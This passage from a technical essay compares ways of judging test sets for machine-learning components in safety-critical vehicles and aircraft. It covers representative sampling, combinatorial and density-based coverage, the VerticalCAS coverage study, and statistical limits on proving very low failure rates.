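They then let $n_0$ vary, in their example from 5 to 20, and report the range of results. Suppose the makers of the pedestrian detector know nothing about the weather and guess that each of the four cells has a share of 25%. They record 100 random trips, 3 of them in night rain. The estimated share of night rain lies between 4.0% and 6.7%, depending on how much they trust their guess. With 1,000 trips, 30 of them in night rain, the range shrinks to 3.1% to 3.4%. The makers can use the width of the range to judge whether they need more records.

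*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with systems made of several language models, uses a related method that fixes only how many observations the initial guess is worth and allows the guess to be anything. If the guess is worth two observations, the 100 trips give a share of night rain between 2.9% and 4.9%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare the estimated shares with the shares $\pi_c$ in the test set by means of the total variation distance:

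$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\sum_c\left|\pi_c-\hat q_c\right|$$

This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any group of cells. In their numerical example, with 1,600 scenarios in 32 cells, it lies between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which would mean an almost perfect match. Such a close match is odd, because they had deliberately put too many difficult scenarios into the test set. The distances grow almost in proportion to $n_0$, as they would if the recorded situations had been the test set's own scenarios. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation but gives no evidence that a real test set was representative.

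The distance is useful for another reason. If the error rates within the cells are right, then using the wrong shares can change the overall error rate by at most

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\times\left(\max_c e_c-\min_c e_c\right)$$

So if a model fails equally often in every cell, its overall failure rate doesn't depend on the assumed frequencies. The pedestrian detector's error rates run from 1% to 20%, so a distance of only 0.05 could shift its overall rate, measured at 2.5%, by almost a full percentage point. Developers need to know the operational profile quite precisely before they can say how often a model with such uneven error rates will fail.

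## The second view: the test set must cover the domain

A random sample can miss a rare condition altogether. If the condition makes up a share $q$ of use and testers draw $n$ cases independently, the probability that none of the cases shows it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A random sample of 1,000 cases has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of missing a condition that occurs once in a thousand cases. If a domain has 100 such conditions, the sample will miss about 37 of them on average. Testers need about 3,000 cases to reduce the chance of missing a particular condition to 5%, and a sample of that size will contain only three cases of it on average.

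Suppose a thousandth of the pedestrian detector's driving takes place at night, in rain, on roads without street lamps, and the model misses every pedestrian there. Those failures add 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the detector can get an excellent score whether or not the sample contains such an image. The score is a fair estimate of the average, but a good average doesn't protect pedestrians on those roads. A fleet processing a million scenes a day would encounter these conditions about a thousand times a day.

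This is the main argument for systematic coverage, which means choosing test cases so that every relevant condition appears. Systematic coverage also makes better use of a limited number of test images. Only 30 of the 1,000 images in the random sample show night rain, so the 95% interval for that cell was wide, from 10% to 37%. If the testers instead took 250 images from each of the four cells and again found a 20% error rate in night rain, the interval would shrink to about 15% to 25%.

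Coverage doesn't require an operational profile, either. A car maker may not know how often its customers will drive through rain at night, but it knows that they will. It can list the conditions before it sells any cars, and check any data set against that list.

Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial test sets because they ignore frequencies, but his first requirement is still that the test cases cover all essential scenarios in the design. He also says that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Supporters of coverage therefore have to decide which combinations of conditions are enough.

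### Why a few conditions at a time may be enough

Software testers have long had the same problem. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has $10^{20}$ combinations of settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions must coincide for a program to fail. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the answer is two. Testers who try every pair of settings will find this fault, however many other settings the oven has.

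The evidence came from several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had reports detailed enough to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in those reports, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and his co-authors added 329 error reports from a NASA data system and saw a similar pattern. Testing pairs was not always enough. On NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, it revealed over 80% of some types of planning bug, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface software.

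The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. If no failure needs more than $t$ conditions, testing all combinations of $t$ values is in a sense as good as testing everything. A set of tests that does this, called a covering array, can be fairly small because each test contains many combinations. With 20 inputs, one test contains 190 pairs of values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo mention a tool that fits all 19,000 possible pairs into 180 tests. About 20,000 tests may cover the more than 48 million combinations of four values.

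Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to machine learning data sets. They treated each image as a test and its properties, such as weather or time of day, as the settings. Lanus and Freeman argue in a 2025 workshop paper, *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, that the approach suits learned models because such models relate combinations of features to an answer. If a single feature predicted the answer, a learned model would usually be unnecessary.

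*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from car accidents. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that required both conditions. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun.

These are only anecdotes, and the figures behind the interaction rule come from conventional programs, in which a given combination normally either triggers a fault or doesn't. A neural network may fail on a fifth of all images of rain at night and handle the rest. The 2004 paper also warns that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as driving software's does. Whether data sets with good coverage reveal more of a model's failures is an empirical question.

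NIST also argues that, because code coverage doesn't apply to many learned components, coverage of the inputs "may be the only way to evaluate test adequacy" for autonomous systems. Advocates of random sampling would dispute that it is the only way.

### Counting combinations

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give formal definitions. Let $U^t$ be the set of all valid combinations of $t$ values, and $D^t$ the set of those that appear in a data set $D$. The $t$-way coverage of the data set is

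$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of elements. A second measure compares two data sets with each other. Its name is set-difference coverage, although a high value means that much is missing. For data sets $A$ and $B$, it is the share of the combinations in $A$ that do not appear in $B$:

$$SDCC^t(A,B)=\frac{|A^t\setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

Suppose the makers of the pedestrian detector record three factors, each with two values. The table lists every combination that appears in their training and test data. A row can represent one image or 10,000, because both measures depend only on whether a combination appears.

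| Data set | Time | Weather | Street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Day | Dry | Yes |
| Training | Day | Dry | No |
| Training | Day | Rain | Yes |
| Training | Night | Dry | Yes |
| Test | Day | Dry | Yes |
| Test | Day | Rain | No |
| Test | Night | Dry | No |
| Test | Night | Rain | Yes |

The three pairs of factors have four combinations each, for a total of 12 pairs of values. All 12 appear in the test data, so the 2-way coverage is 100%. The training data contain nine of them, or 75%. They lack night with rain, night without lamps, and rain without lamps. The set-difference coverage of the test data relative to the training data is therefore 3/12, or 25%. The set-difference coverage of the training data relative to the test data is zero, because every pair in the training data also appears in the test data.

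The results look worse for combinations of all three factors. There are eight of these and each data set contains four, so the 3-way coverage is 50% for both. Three of the four combinations in the test data are new to the model, which raises the set-difference coverage to 75%. Although the test data cover every pair, they contain no image of a rainy night without street lamps.

The percentages also depend on which combinations count as valid. Lanus and Freeman illustrate coverage with a table of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three properties. The table covers 10 of the 12 possible pairs of property values, or 83%. One of the missing pairs is having hair and not giving birth to live young. The platypus has this combination, but someone who didn't know that might exclude the pair as impossible and report a coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

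*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) describes a similar problem in driving. A small simulation may include snow under a cloudy sky and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. If the testers assume that every combination of interest occurs somewhere in their data, the calculation will not count snow in sunshine as missing.

Even the term "2-way coverage" has more than one meaning. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) gives an example of four tests on a system with four yes-or-no settings. The tests cover 19 of the 24 pairs of values, or 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of settings that are tested in all four combinations. Two of the six pairs qualify, which gives 33%. The detector's training data would score 0% on the stricter measure instead of 75%, because each of the three pairs of factors lacks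 a combination.

Still, counting combinations reveals gaps that experienced engineers leave. The 2012 paper analyses more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software that engineers had carefully put together. About 18% of the pairs of variables lacked at least one combination of values. According to the 2021 paper, engineers' handwritten tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered 78.6% of 2-way combinations on average, 57% of 3-way combinations and 13% of 6-way combinations.

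### Measuring coverage without cells

Many conditions, such as altitude or brightness, vary continuously. Testers can divide them into intervals or measure how much of the domain their samples fill.

The simplest such measure uses the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the samples. Coverage is the share of the domain inside the hull. If a domain has two parameters, brightness and rain intensity, four images at the extreme corners give 100% coverage even with no images in between. Stefani and colleagues, who review work on these measures by Hirschle and others, point out that new samples inside the hull do not change the result.

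*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) warns that the hull can also be too large and enclose regions outside the true domain. For example, a car's domain may allow heavy rain only at low speed, and high speed only in dry weather. A hull around samples of both would include moderate rain at moderately high speed, which the domain excludes.

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) keeps the hull but also checks for gaps inside it. The check divides the plane into areas by assigning each point to its nearest sample. If a few samples have much larger areas than the others, there are large gaps around them.

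The hull has the opposite problem when the data has many dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing data. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, so nearly every new photograph would count as outside, however ordinary. Testers can avoid this by calculating the hull for a few written parameters, but then the result applies only to those parameters.

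Another approach is to draw a sphere around each sample and measure the space that the spheres fill. The measured coverage depends heavily on the radius. Stefani and colleagues note that it can exceed 100%, which can happen when spheres near the edge stick out of the domain. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) finds that such neighbourhoods tend to exaggerate coverage when samples are sparse. It instead uses alpha-shapes, which testers can adjust to anything between the bare points and the full hull. Spheres can also make coverage look far too low when there are many parameters. If a domain has ten parameters on equal scales, a sphere as wide as the domain fills only 0.25% of it.

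Kernel density estimation replaces each sphere with a smooth bump that is highest at the sample. The sum of the bumps shows how densely the samples fill each region, and the low areas are the gaps. Stefani and colleagues report that this method showed promise with many parameters and could locate the gaps, which a single percentage can't do. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) counts a region as covered only if the density of scenarios there exceeds a minimum, so one isolated scenario isn't enough.

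Testers still have to choose the width of the bumps, and wide bumps can hide narrow gaps. For example, a low sun shines straight into the camera only within a small range of angles. If the test set has plenty of samples on either side of that range, the estimated density there may look adequate even though no image shows the sun in that position.

*Defining Operational Conditions* goes further and uses kernels to derive the ODD from recorded data, without expert knowledge. This may help when nobody has written the domain down. But the same data can't show that the test set is complete, since any condition missing from the data will tend to be missing from the ODD too.

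All distance-based measures also need a common scale for different parameters. Someone has to decide how many feet of altitude count as the same distance as one second, and whether cases that are close on this scale are also similar for the model.

### VerticalCAS, step by step

The German Aerospace Center's study of VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, uses a five-step method based on intervals, or bins. Stefani and colleagues wanted a criterion that someone could check exhaustively. They remove irrelevant combinations of bins, then require each remaining combination to contain at least one recorded state.

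The first step is to group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become a single parameter, as long as this doesn't hide differences that matter for safety. Stefani and colleagues skipped this step because VerticalCAS has only five variables.

Next, they look for dependencies between the variables and separate those that follow from physics from those estimated from data. They can use physics to prove that a combination is impossible or harmless, but they can use statistics only to show that it is rare. They would leave out rare combinations only if the certification authority agreed. Leaving them out would also make the test depend on estimated frequencies again, which coverage was supposed to avoid.

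The third step turns these dependencies into constraints. Stefani and colleagues treat a vertical distance of less than 100 feet at the closest point as a near-collision. In their scenarios the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. If $\tau$ is the number of seconds until the aircraft are closest, the largest difference in altitude, in feet, that can still lead to a near-collision is

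$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\;100+53.3\,\tau\right)$$

Only differences of up to 633 feet matter with ten seconds left, but the whole range of 1,500 feet in either direction matters with more than about 26 seconds left. A second constraint removes all states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

The fourth step divides the variables into bins, with 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 60 for the time and nine for the previous advice to the pilot. This makes 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues then reduced the intruder's vertical speed, which was fixed in their scenarios, to a single bin. They did the same with the previous advice, which helps to keep the system from changing its advice every second but doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 192,000 combinations, which the constraints reduced to 76,416.

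The last step is to count the combinations that contain data.

| Space | Combinations | With data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The low percentages are unsurprising because the 1.97 million rows came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. But they show that a data set's size is a poor measure of its coverage. Each combination that contains any data has roughly 300 rows on average. Most values of each variable occur, as the same team found when it checked similar data one variable at a time, but only in a small share of the possible combinations.

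Coverage fell because the constraints removed 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations with data, or 69%. A likely reason is that an aircraft following the system's advice soon moves away from the intruder. The study lists the 74,415 combinations without data, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues say that they removed only combinations that are provably impossible or non-critical. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which assumes the fastest possible approach, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and slowly descending, with 20 seconds left. It is moving away, but the pilot still has time to climb back into danger. A faulty model might advise that climb, and a test set without such states would not reveal the fault.

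Most of the reduction also came from fixing two variables. The constraints only cut the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416. Real intruders climb and descend, and restoring the 32 bins for their vertical speed would turn the 192,000 combinations back into more than six million and change which aircraft count as moving apart. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the altitude limit would have to allow for both aircraft's speeds, and present their study as a proof of concept.

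### How bins and factors determine the answer

The altitude bins in the VerticalCAS study are 30 feet wide, which is less than the height of an Airbus A320. If the bins for altitude, vertical speed and time were all twice as wide, there would be 24,000 combinations before the constraints instead of 192,000. The same data would then cover between 3.4% and 27% of them, depending on how closely the occupied bins cluster. With a single bin, one row would give 100% coverage. Even if each of the 1.97 million rows fell into a different combination, they would cover less than 4% of the original 55 million combinations.

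A company could therefore improve its coverage just by choosing wider bins. In the German team's companion paper on representativeness, Stefani and colleagues want developers to fix the number of bins in advance and not adjust it to pass. In the VerticalCAS study, they also recommend narrower bins where a parameter matters more for safety, although they used equal widths in their demonstration.

Ideally, a model would behave the same way throughout each bin. Testers of conventional software often assume this when they divide a continuous input into classes. They expect a program that handles one value in a class correctly to handle the others too. Kuhn and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many cases if the classes are well chosen. It is harder to defend for neural networks. Nessler and colleagues argue that a network may fail on an input that lies between others it handles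 correctly.

The choice of factors can matter just as much. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about pictures, points out that this choice determines what a coverage guarantee means. Suppose testers can distort a picture in four ways, each at three strengths, and do the same to the question. If they treat the distorted picture and the distorted question as two factors with 12 values each, covering every pair of values takes 144 tests. If they treat the type and strength of each distortion as four separate factors, they need only 16 tests. They could report 100% 2-way coverage in both cases.

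Leaving out an important factor can make a coverage result meaningless. Cody and colleagues described images of handwritten digits by four simple properties, only one of which depended on rotation, and then rotated the images. In early experiments that left out that property, they found no correlation between coverage and the model's errors.

Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which factors matter. Developers build one test set that contains every combination of interest. For each combination, they train a new model on data that lack it, keeping the rest of the training the same. If the new model does significantly worse on test cases with the missing combination than on the others, the combination is important. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft it found and the share of its detections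 that were correct. Season affected only the share it found, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither.

The method replaces guesses with measurements, but it requires training a new model for every combination. It also works only for factors someone has identified and recorded. If the domain description leaves out a relevant parameter, as in the cases Kaakai and colleagues call novelty, the data may fill every cell and still miss the conditions in which the model fails.

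### What one case in a cell can show

Stefani and colleagues call coverage an "exercising criterion". A recorded state in a bin shows that someone tested the system there, but not that it behaved correctly. They compare filling a bin to meeting only the first of three conditions that an older model of software testing sets for a test to reveal a fault. The program must run the faulty code, this must produce an error in its internal state, and the error must reach the output.

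Even if testers check the output for every case, they learn little about a cell from a single case. A model that fails on 20% of the images in a cell has an 80% chance of getting a single random image right. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate in the cell is below 20%, testers need 14 independent images from the cell and no errors. To show that it is below 1%, they need 299. Meeting the 1% standard for all 76,416 combinations in the VerticalCAS study would take almost 23 million independent cases.

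Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, use a measure that at least takes the number of cases into account. They developed it for the training data of models that plan a car's path. If $c(s)$ is the number of recorded scenes of type $s$, and $n$ is the minimum that the developers want, the coverage of that type is

$$\text{Coverage}(s)=\frac{\min(n,\,c(s))}{n}$$

With a minimum of 14 examples, a type of scene with one example has 7% coverage, whereas it would count as fully covered in the VerticalCAS study. Braat and colleagues also require more examples of complex scenes before they consider a model competent to handle them. Testers could apply the same formula to a test set, but they would have to justify the minimum.

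In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, practitioners considered a coverage-based method highly relevant to their work, but found it difficult to set a coverage target and to judge how much coverage they could achieve. Some researchers don't rely on coverage alone. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) recommends covering arrays for finding combinations of properties to which an object detector is sensitive, but notes that testers typically use them to supplement other techniques, such as random testing, because a fault may depend on more factors than the array covers.

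## The third view: test data cannot support the claim alone

People who rely on random sampling or coverage assume that a good enough test set can justify using a model throughout its domain. Some safety engineers doubt this, because a dangerous failure may be so rare that no practical test set would reveal it. Another reason for doubt is that people describe a domain in words, while a neural network receives only numbers.

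### How many failure-free cases a claim requires

For a given claim, the smallest possible test is one in which the model makes no errors. If a model fails on a share $p$ of all cases, its chance of getting through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ need enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

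$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The approximation also implies that $n$ cases without a failure show a failure rate below about $3/n$.

The runway detector of Durand and colleagues is allowed to miss at most one runway in 10,000, so testers need about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A detector that misses one runway in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. A test that it would pass reliably requires the 315,000 approaches calculated earlier.

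Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion failure-free cases. Aviation authorities set limits of this order for catastrophic failures, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why such a strict limit isn't absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that fails once in a billion hours still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years.

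Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated at NASA how much testing such a limit would require. If a system may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, it must average about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs in one experimental program that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

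Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Neural networks can often process stored images faster than a camera takes them, but Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct. For a pedestrian detector, the hard part is collecting and labeling billions of independent images.

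*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to drive just as many miles. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

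The size argument is decisive against claims about catastrophes but has little force against an ordinary accuracy claim, because the amount of test data needed depends on how rare the failure is. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and by the same formula, a claim to match that rate needs only about 4 million injury-free miles. For a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the 299 cases calculated earlier are enough.

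#### Splitting the claim between two systems

Engineers could try to avoid the huge test by combining two detectors that each fail once in 10,000 cases. If the failures were independent, both detectors would fail together only once in 100 million cases, and testers could check each one on about 30,000 cases instead of 300 million. But if the failures have a correlation $\rho$, the probability that both detectors fail is

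$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, this is about one in a million, a hundred times the rate for independent detectors.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) finds that redundant detectors reduce the testing needed about as much as independent ones would only if the correlation between their failures is as small as the failure rate itself. Even then, its best-case estimate is 36.9 billion frames for two detectors and about 5 billion for three. Such small correlations are also unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for any program, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. For example, two detectors built by separate teams may both miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road.

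### Why correlated cases count for less

All these numbers assume independent cases. Consecutive frames of a video show nearly the same scene, so if a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If every pair of outcomes has the correlation $c$, the measured error rate is only as precise as it would be with this many independent cases:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,c}$$

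Suppose testers take 100 frames from each of ten drives, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a drive and none between drives. The thousand frames are then worth about 20 independent frames, or two per drive. With a correlation of 0.1 within a drive, they are worth about 92.

Longer drives don't solve the problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which applies the formula to people's ratings of AI answers, shows that the required number of correlated cases can become infinite. One drive is never equivalent to more than $1/c$ independent frames, however many frames testers take from it. If the correlation $c$ is 0.01, that limit is 100, so testers would need at least 300 separate drives to match 30,000 independent frames.

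In a long video, the correlation between frames usually fades as the time between them grows. If it decays exponentially with a decay time of $\tau$ frames, $k$ frames are equivalent to about $k/(2\tau)$ independent ones, according to a formula in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). At 30 frames per second and a decay time of ten seconds, $\tau$ is 300, so an hour of video has 108,000 frames but is equivalent to only about 180 independent ones. Testers would need about 167 hours of video to get the equivalent of 30,000 independent frames.

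*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that putting this effective number into the zero-failure bound can give the wrong answer. The formula describes how precise an average is, and the average correlation doesn't determine the chance of seeing no failures. Suppose a detector never fails on 47% of drives and fails on 19% of the frames in all others. Its average error rate is 10% and the correlation within a drive is 0.1. Testers who record a single drive have a 47% chance of seeing no failure, however long the drive lasts, while the effective number would suggest a chance of about 35%. Another detector could have the same average and correlation but fail sometimes on every drive, and a long enough recording would then almost certainly reveal a failure.

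#### When a perfect record should worry an assessor

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study what happens when failures come in runs. In their model, a system fails with probability $x$, but after one failure it fails again with probability $\lambda$. The chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

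If $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If a system fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, but its failures come in runs that last 1,000 demands on average, it has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 consecutive tests. With independent failures, its chance would be practically zero.

Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but sees a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. As the system passes more tests, this confidence first rises, then falls towards zero, because a very long perfect record could also come from a bad system if the tests were too easy or the checker missed its failures. More tests of the same kind can't rule this out.

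The result is different if the system might have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same authors, gives the example of a nuclear protection system that an assessor considers 70% likely to be fault-free. The assessor's confidence then levels off instead of collapsing. Salako and Zhao do not apply this result to self-driving cars, because nobody can expect a learned driving system to be perfect.

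### Whether a human description fits the model's domain

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), a position paper for the SAFECOMP conference, University of York safety researchers Philippa Ryan and John McDermid argue that the written ODD is the wrong description of where a model works. A bigger test set wouldn't answer this objection. If engineers design a pump for a range of temperatures, a simple sensor can detect when the pump leaves that range, and a human operator will understand the limits much as the designers did. A neural network, however, receives an array of numbers, and the differences that affect its output may not be the ones people would write down.

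A greyscale photograph of an empty street, 100 by 100 pixels, is an array of 10,000 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels changes all 10,000 values, though a person will hardly notice. Adding a distant pedestrian, 5 pixels wide and 12 high, changes only 60 values, perhaps by 100 levels each. The usual distance between two arrays is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. By this measure, the original photograph is closer to the one with the pedestrian, at a distance of about 775, than to the brighter one, at a distance of 1,000.

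This doesn't prove that a trained network would confuse the two. Training on varied pictures usually makes the output less sensitive to overall brightness, so the distance between arrays is a poor guide to what the network will do. The argument needs evidence that trained networks respond to differences people would ignore, or fail to respond to differences people care about. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that the object detector YOLO v5 labelled as a bus. Durand and colleagues describe local instability, where a small change to the input greatly changes the output, as a major way learned models fail. They think it is unlikely to be a problem for camera images of an airport, but still want developers to test for it.

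Ryan and McDermid's other example is weaker. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, after its software repeatedly reclassified her. The accident shows that a learned system can fail badly on something that people recognise at once. But "a pedestrian pushing a bicycle" is easy to write down, and a more careful human description of the domain could have included it.

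The argument is a stronger objection to coverage than to random sampling. Testers who fill every cell of a written domain may never include a mural, because no cell requires one. A random sample of street scenes will contain murals as often as streets do, whether or not anybody thought of them, but it may need to be enormous before it contains a rare mural that looks like a bus. Testers may therefore not know where to look (the description argument) and can't count on finding the failure by chance (the size argument).

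Ryan and McDermid worry that engineers will respond by adding ever more detail to the ODD and gain "false confidence". They propose starting with the human description, then examining the trained model to find out where it works. Engineers would try to handle each gap between the two at the system level, and retrain only if a gap is dangerous and they have no better remedy. But they would have to translate what they find inside the network into real-world terms, so the original problem could return. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that this is a substantial challenge and are unsure how feasible the approach is.

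### Adding prior evidence to the test result

One way to reduce the number of tests is to count what engineers already know. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show how little the tests contribute if the assessor starts with no knowledge. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

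$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours first.

A prior can do much better, but an assessor who must specify a full probability distribution will probably include assumptions that the evidence doesn't support. Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires the assessor to state only a probability $\theta$ that the car meets an ambitious goal $\epsilon$. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

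If the tests show no failures, the worst prior puts a probability of $\theta$ on a failure rate of exactly $\epsilon$, and the rest on a rate just above the limit $p$ that the assessor wants to claim. To reach a confidence of $C$, the company needs roughly this many miles:

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\dfrac{C}{1-C}-\ln\dfrac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p-\epsilon}$$

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal, $\epsilon$, at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. An assessor who was 95% sure from the start would need no miles at all. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the death rate is below $\epsilon$.

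The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, that engineers can verify without machine learning. A developer's past record is a weaker source. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successful projects out of $n$, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes would justify 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its product met the goal, and showing that for Zhao's goal by driving alone would take about 27 billion death-free miles per product.

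A single death can also erase the saving in test miles. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the assessor who is 90% sure needs about 190 million miles without a death, but 3.88 billion miles if there has been one death. Under this method, a car that meets the goal might be almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

More recently, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the worst case for a different quantity, the probability that the software handles the next $m$ demands without failing. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software fails at most once in a million demands, and it then passes 30,000 tests. The assessor can then be at least 97.9% sure that it will handle the next 10,000 demands. Without the tests, the figure would be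 89%, and with the tests but no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 75%. The calculation assumes independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

### What proofs and simulations add

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a program proves that a detector will still find the pedestrian in a street photograph of 100 by 100 pixels if each pixel changes by up to two brightness levels. This proof can cover about $10^{6{,}990}$ pictures, far more than anyone could test. But the pictures all look almost identical, so the proof does not cover the same street at dusk.

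Durand and colleagues judged the programs slow and limited in 2023, although the programs had worked on a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Most dealt with noise in individual pixels. Some could handle changes in brightness or scale, but these needed a special training process or a complete model of how the camera forms an image.

Even with larger networks and faster programs, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For a collision-avoidance system with a few numerical inputs, engineers can write down which advice is safe. They can't define a pedestrian that way, so they can prove that a detector's answer stays the same when a photograph changes slightly, but not that the answer is right on every street.

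Durand and colleagues prefer a statistical verifier. It treats the domain as a space of parameters and runs the model in a simulator, concentrating on the conditions most informative about its failures. It fits a simple approximation to the results and uses this to estimate the overall failure probability. This takes far fewer runs than random sampling when failures are rare. But the estimate is only as good as the simulator and the choice of parameters. For example, a simulator without murals can't show how the model responds to them.

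### Monitors and simple backups

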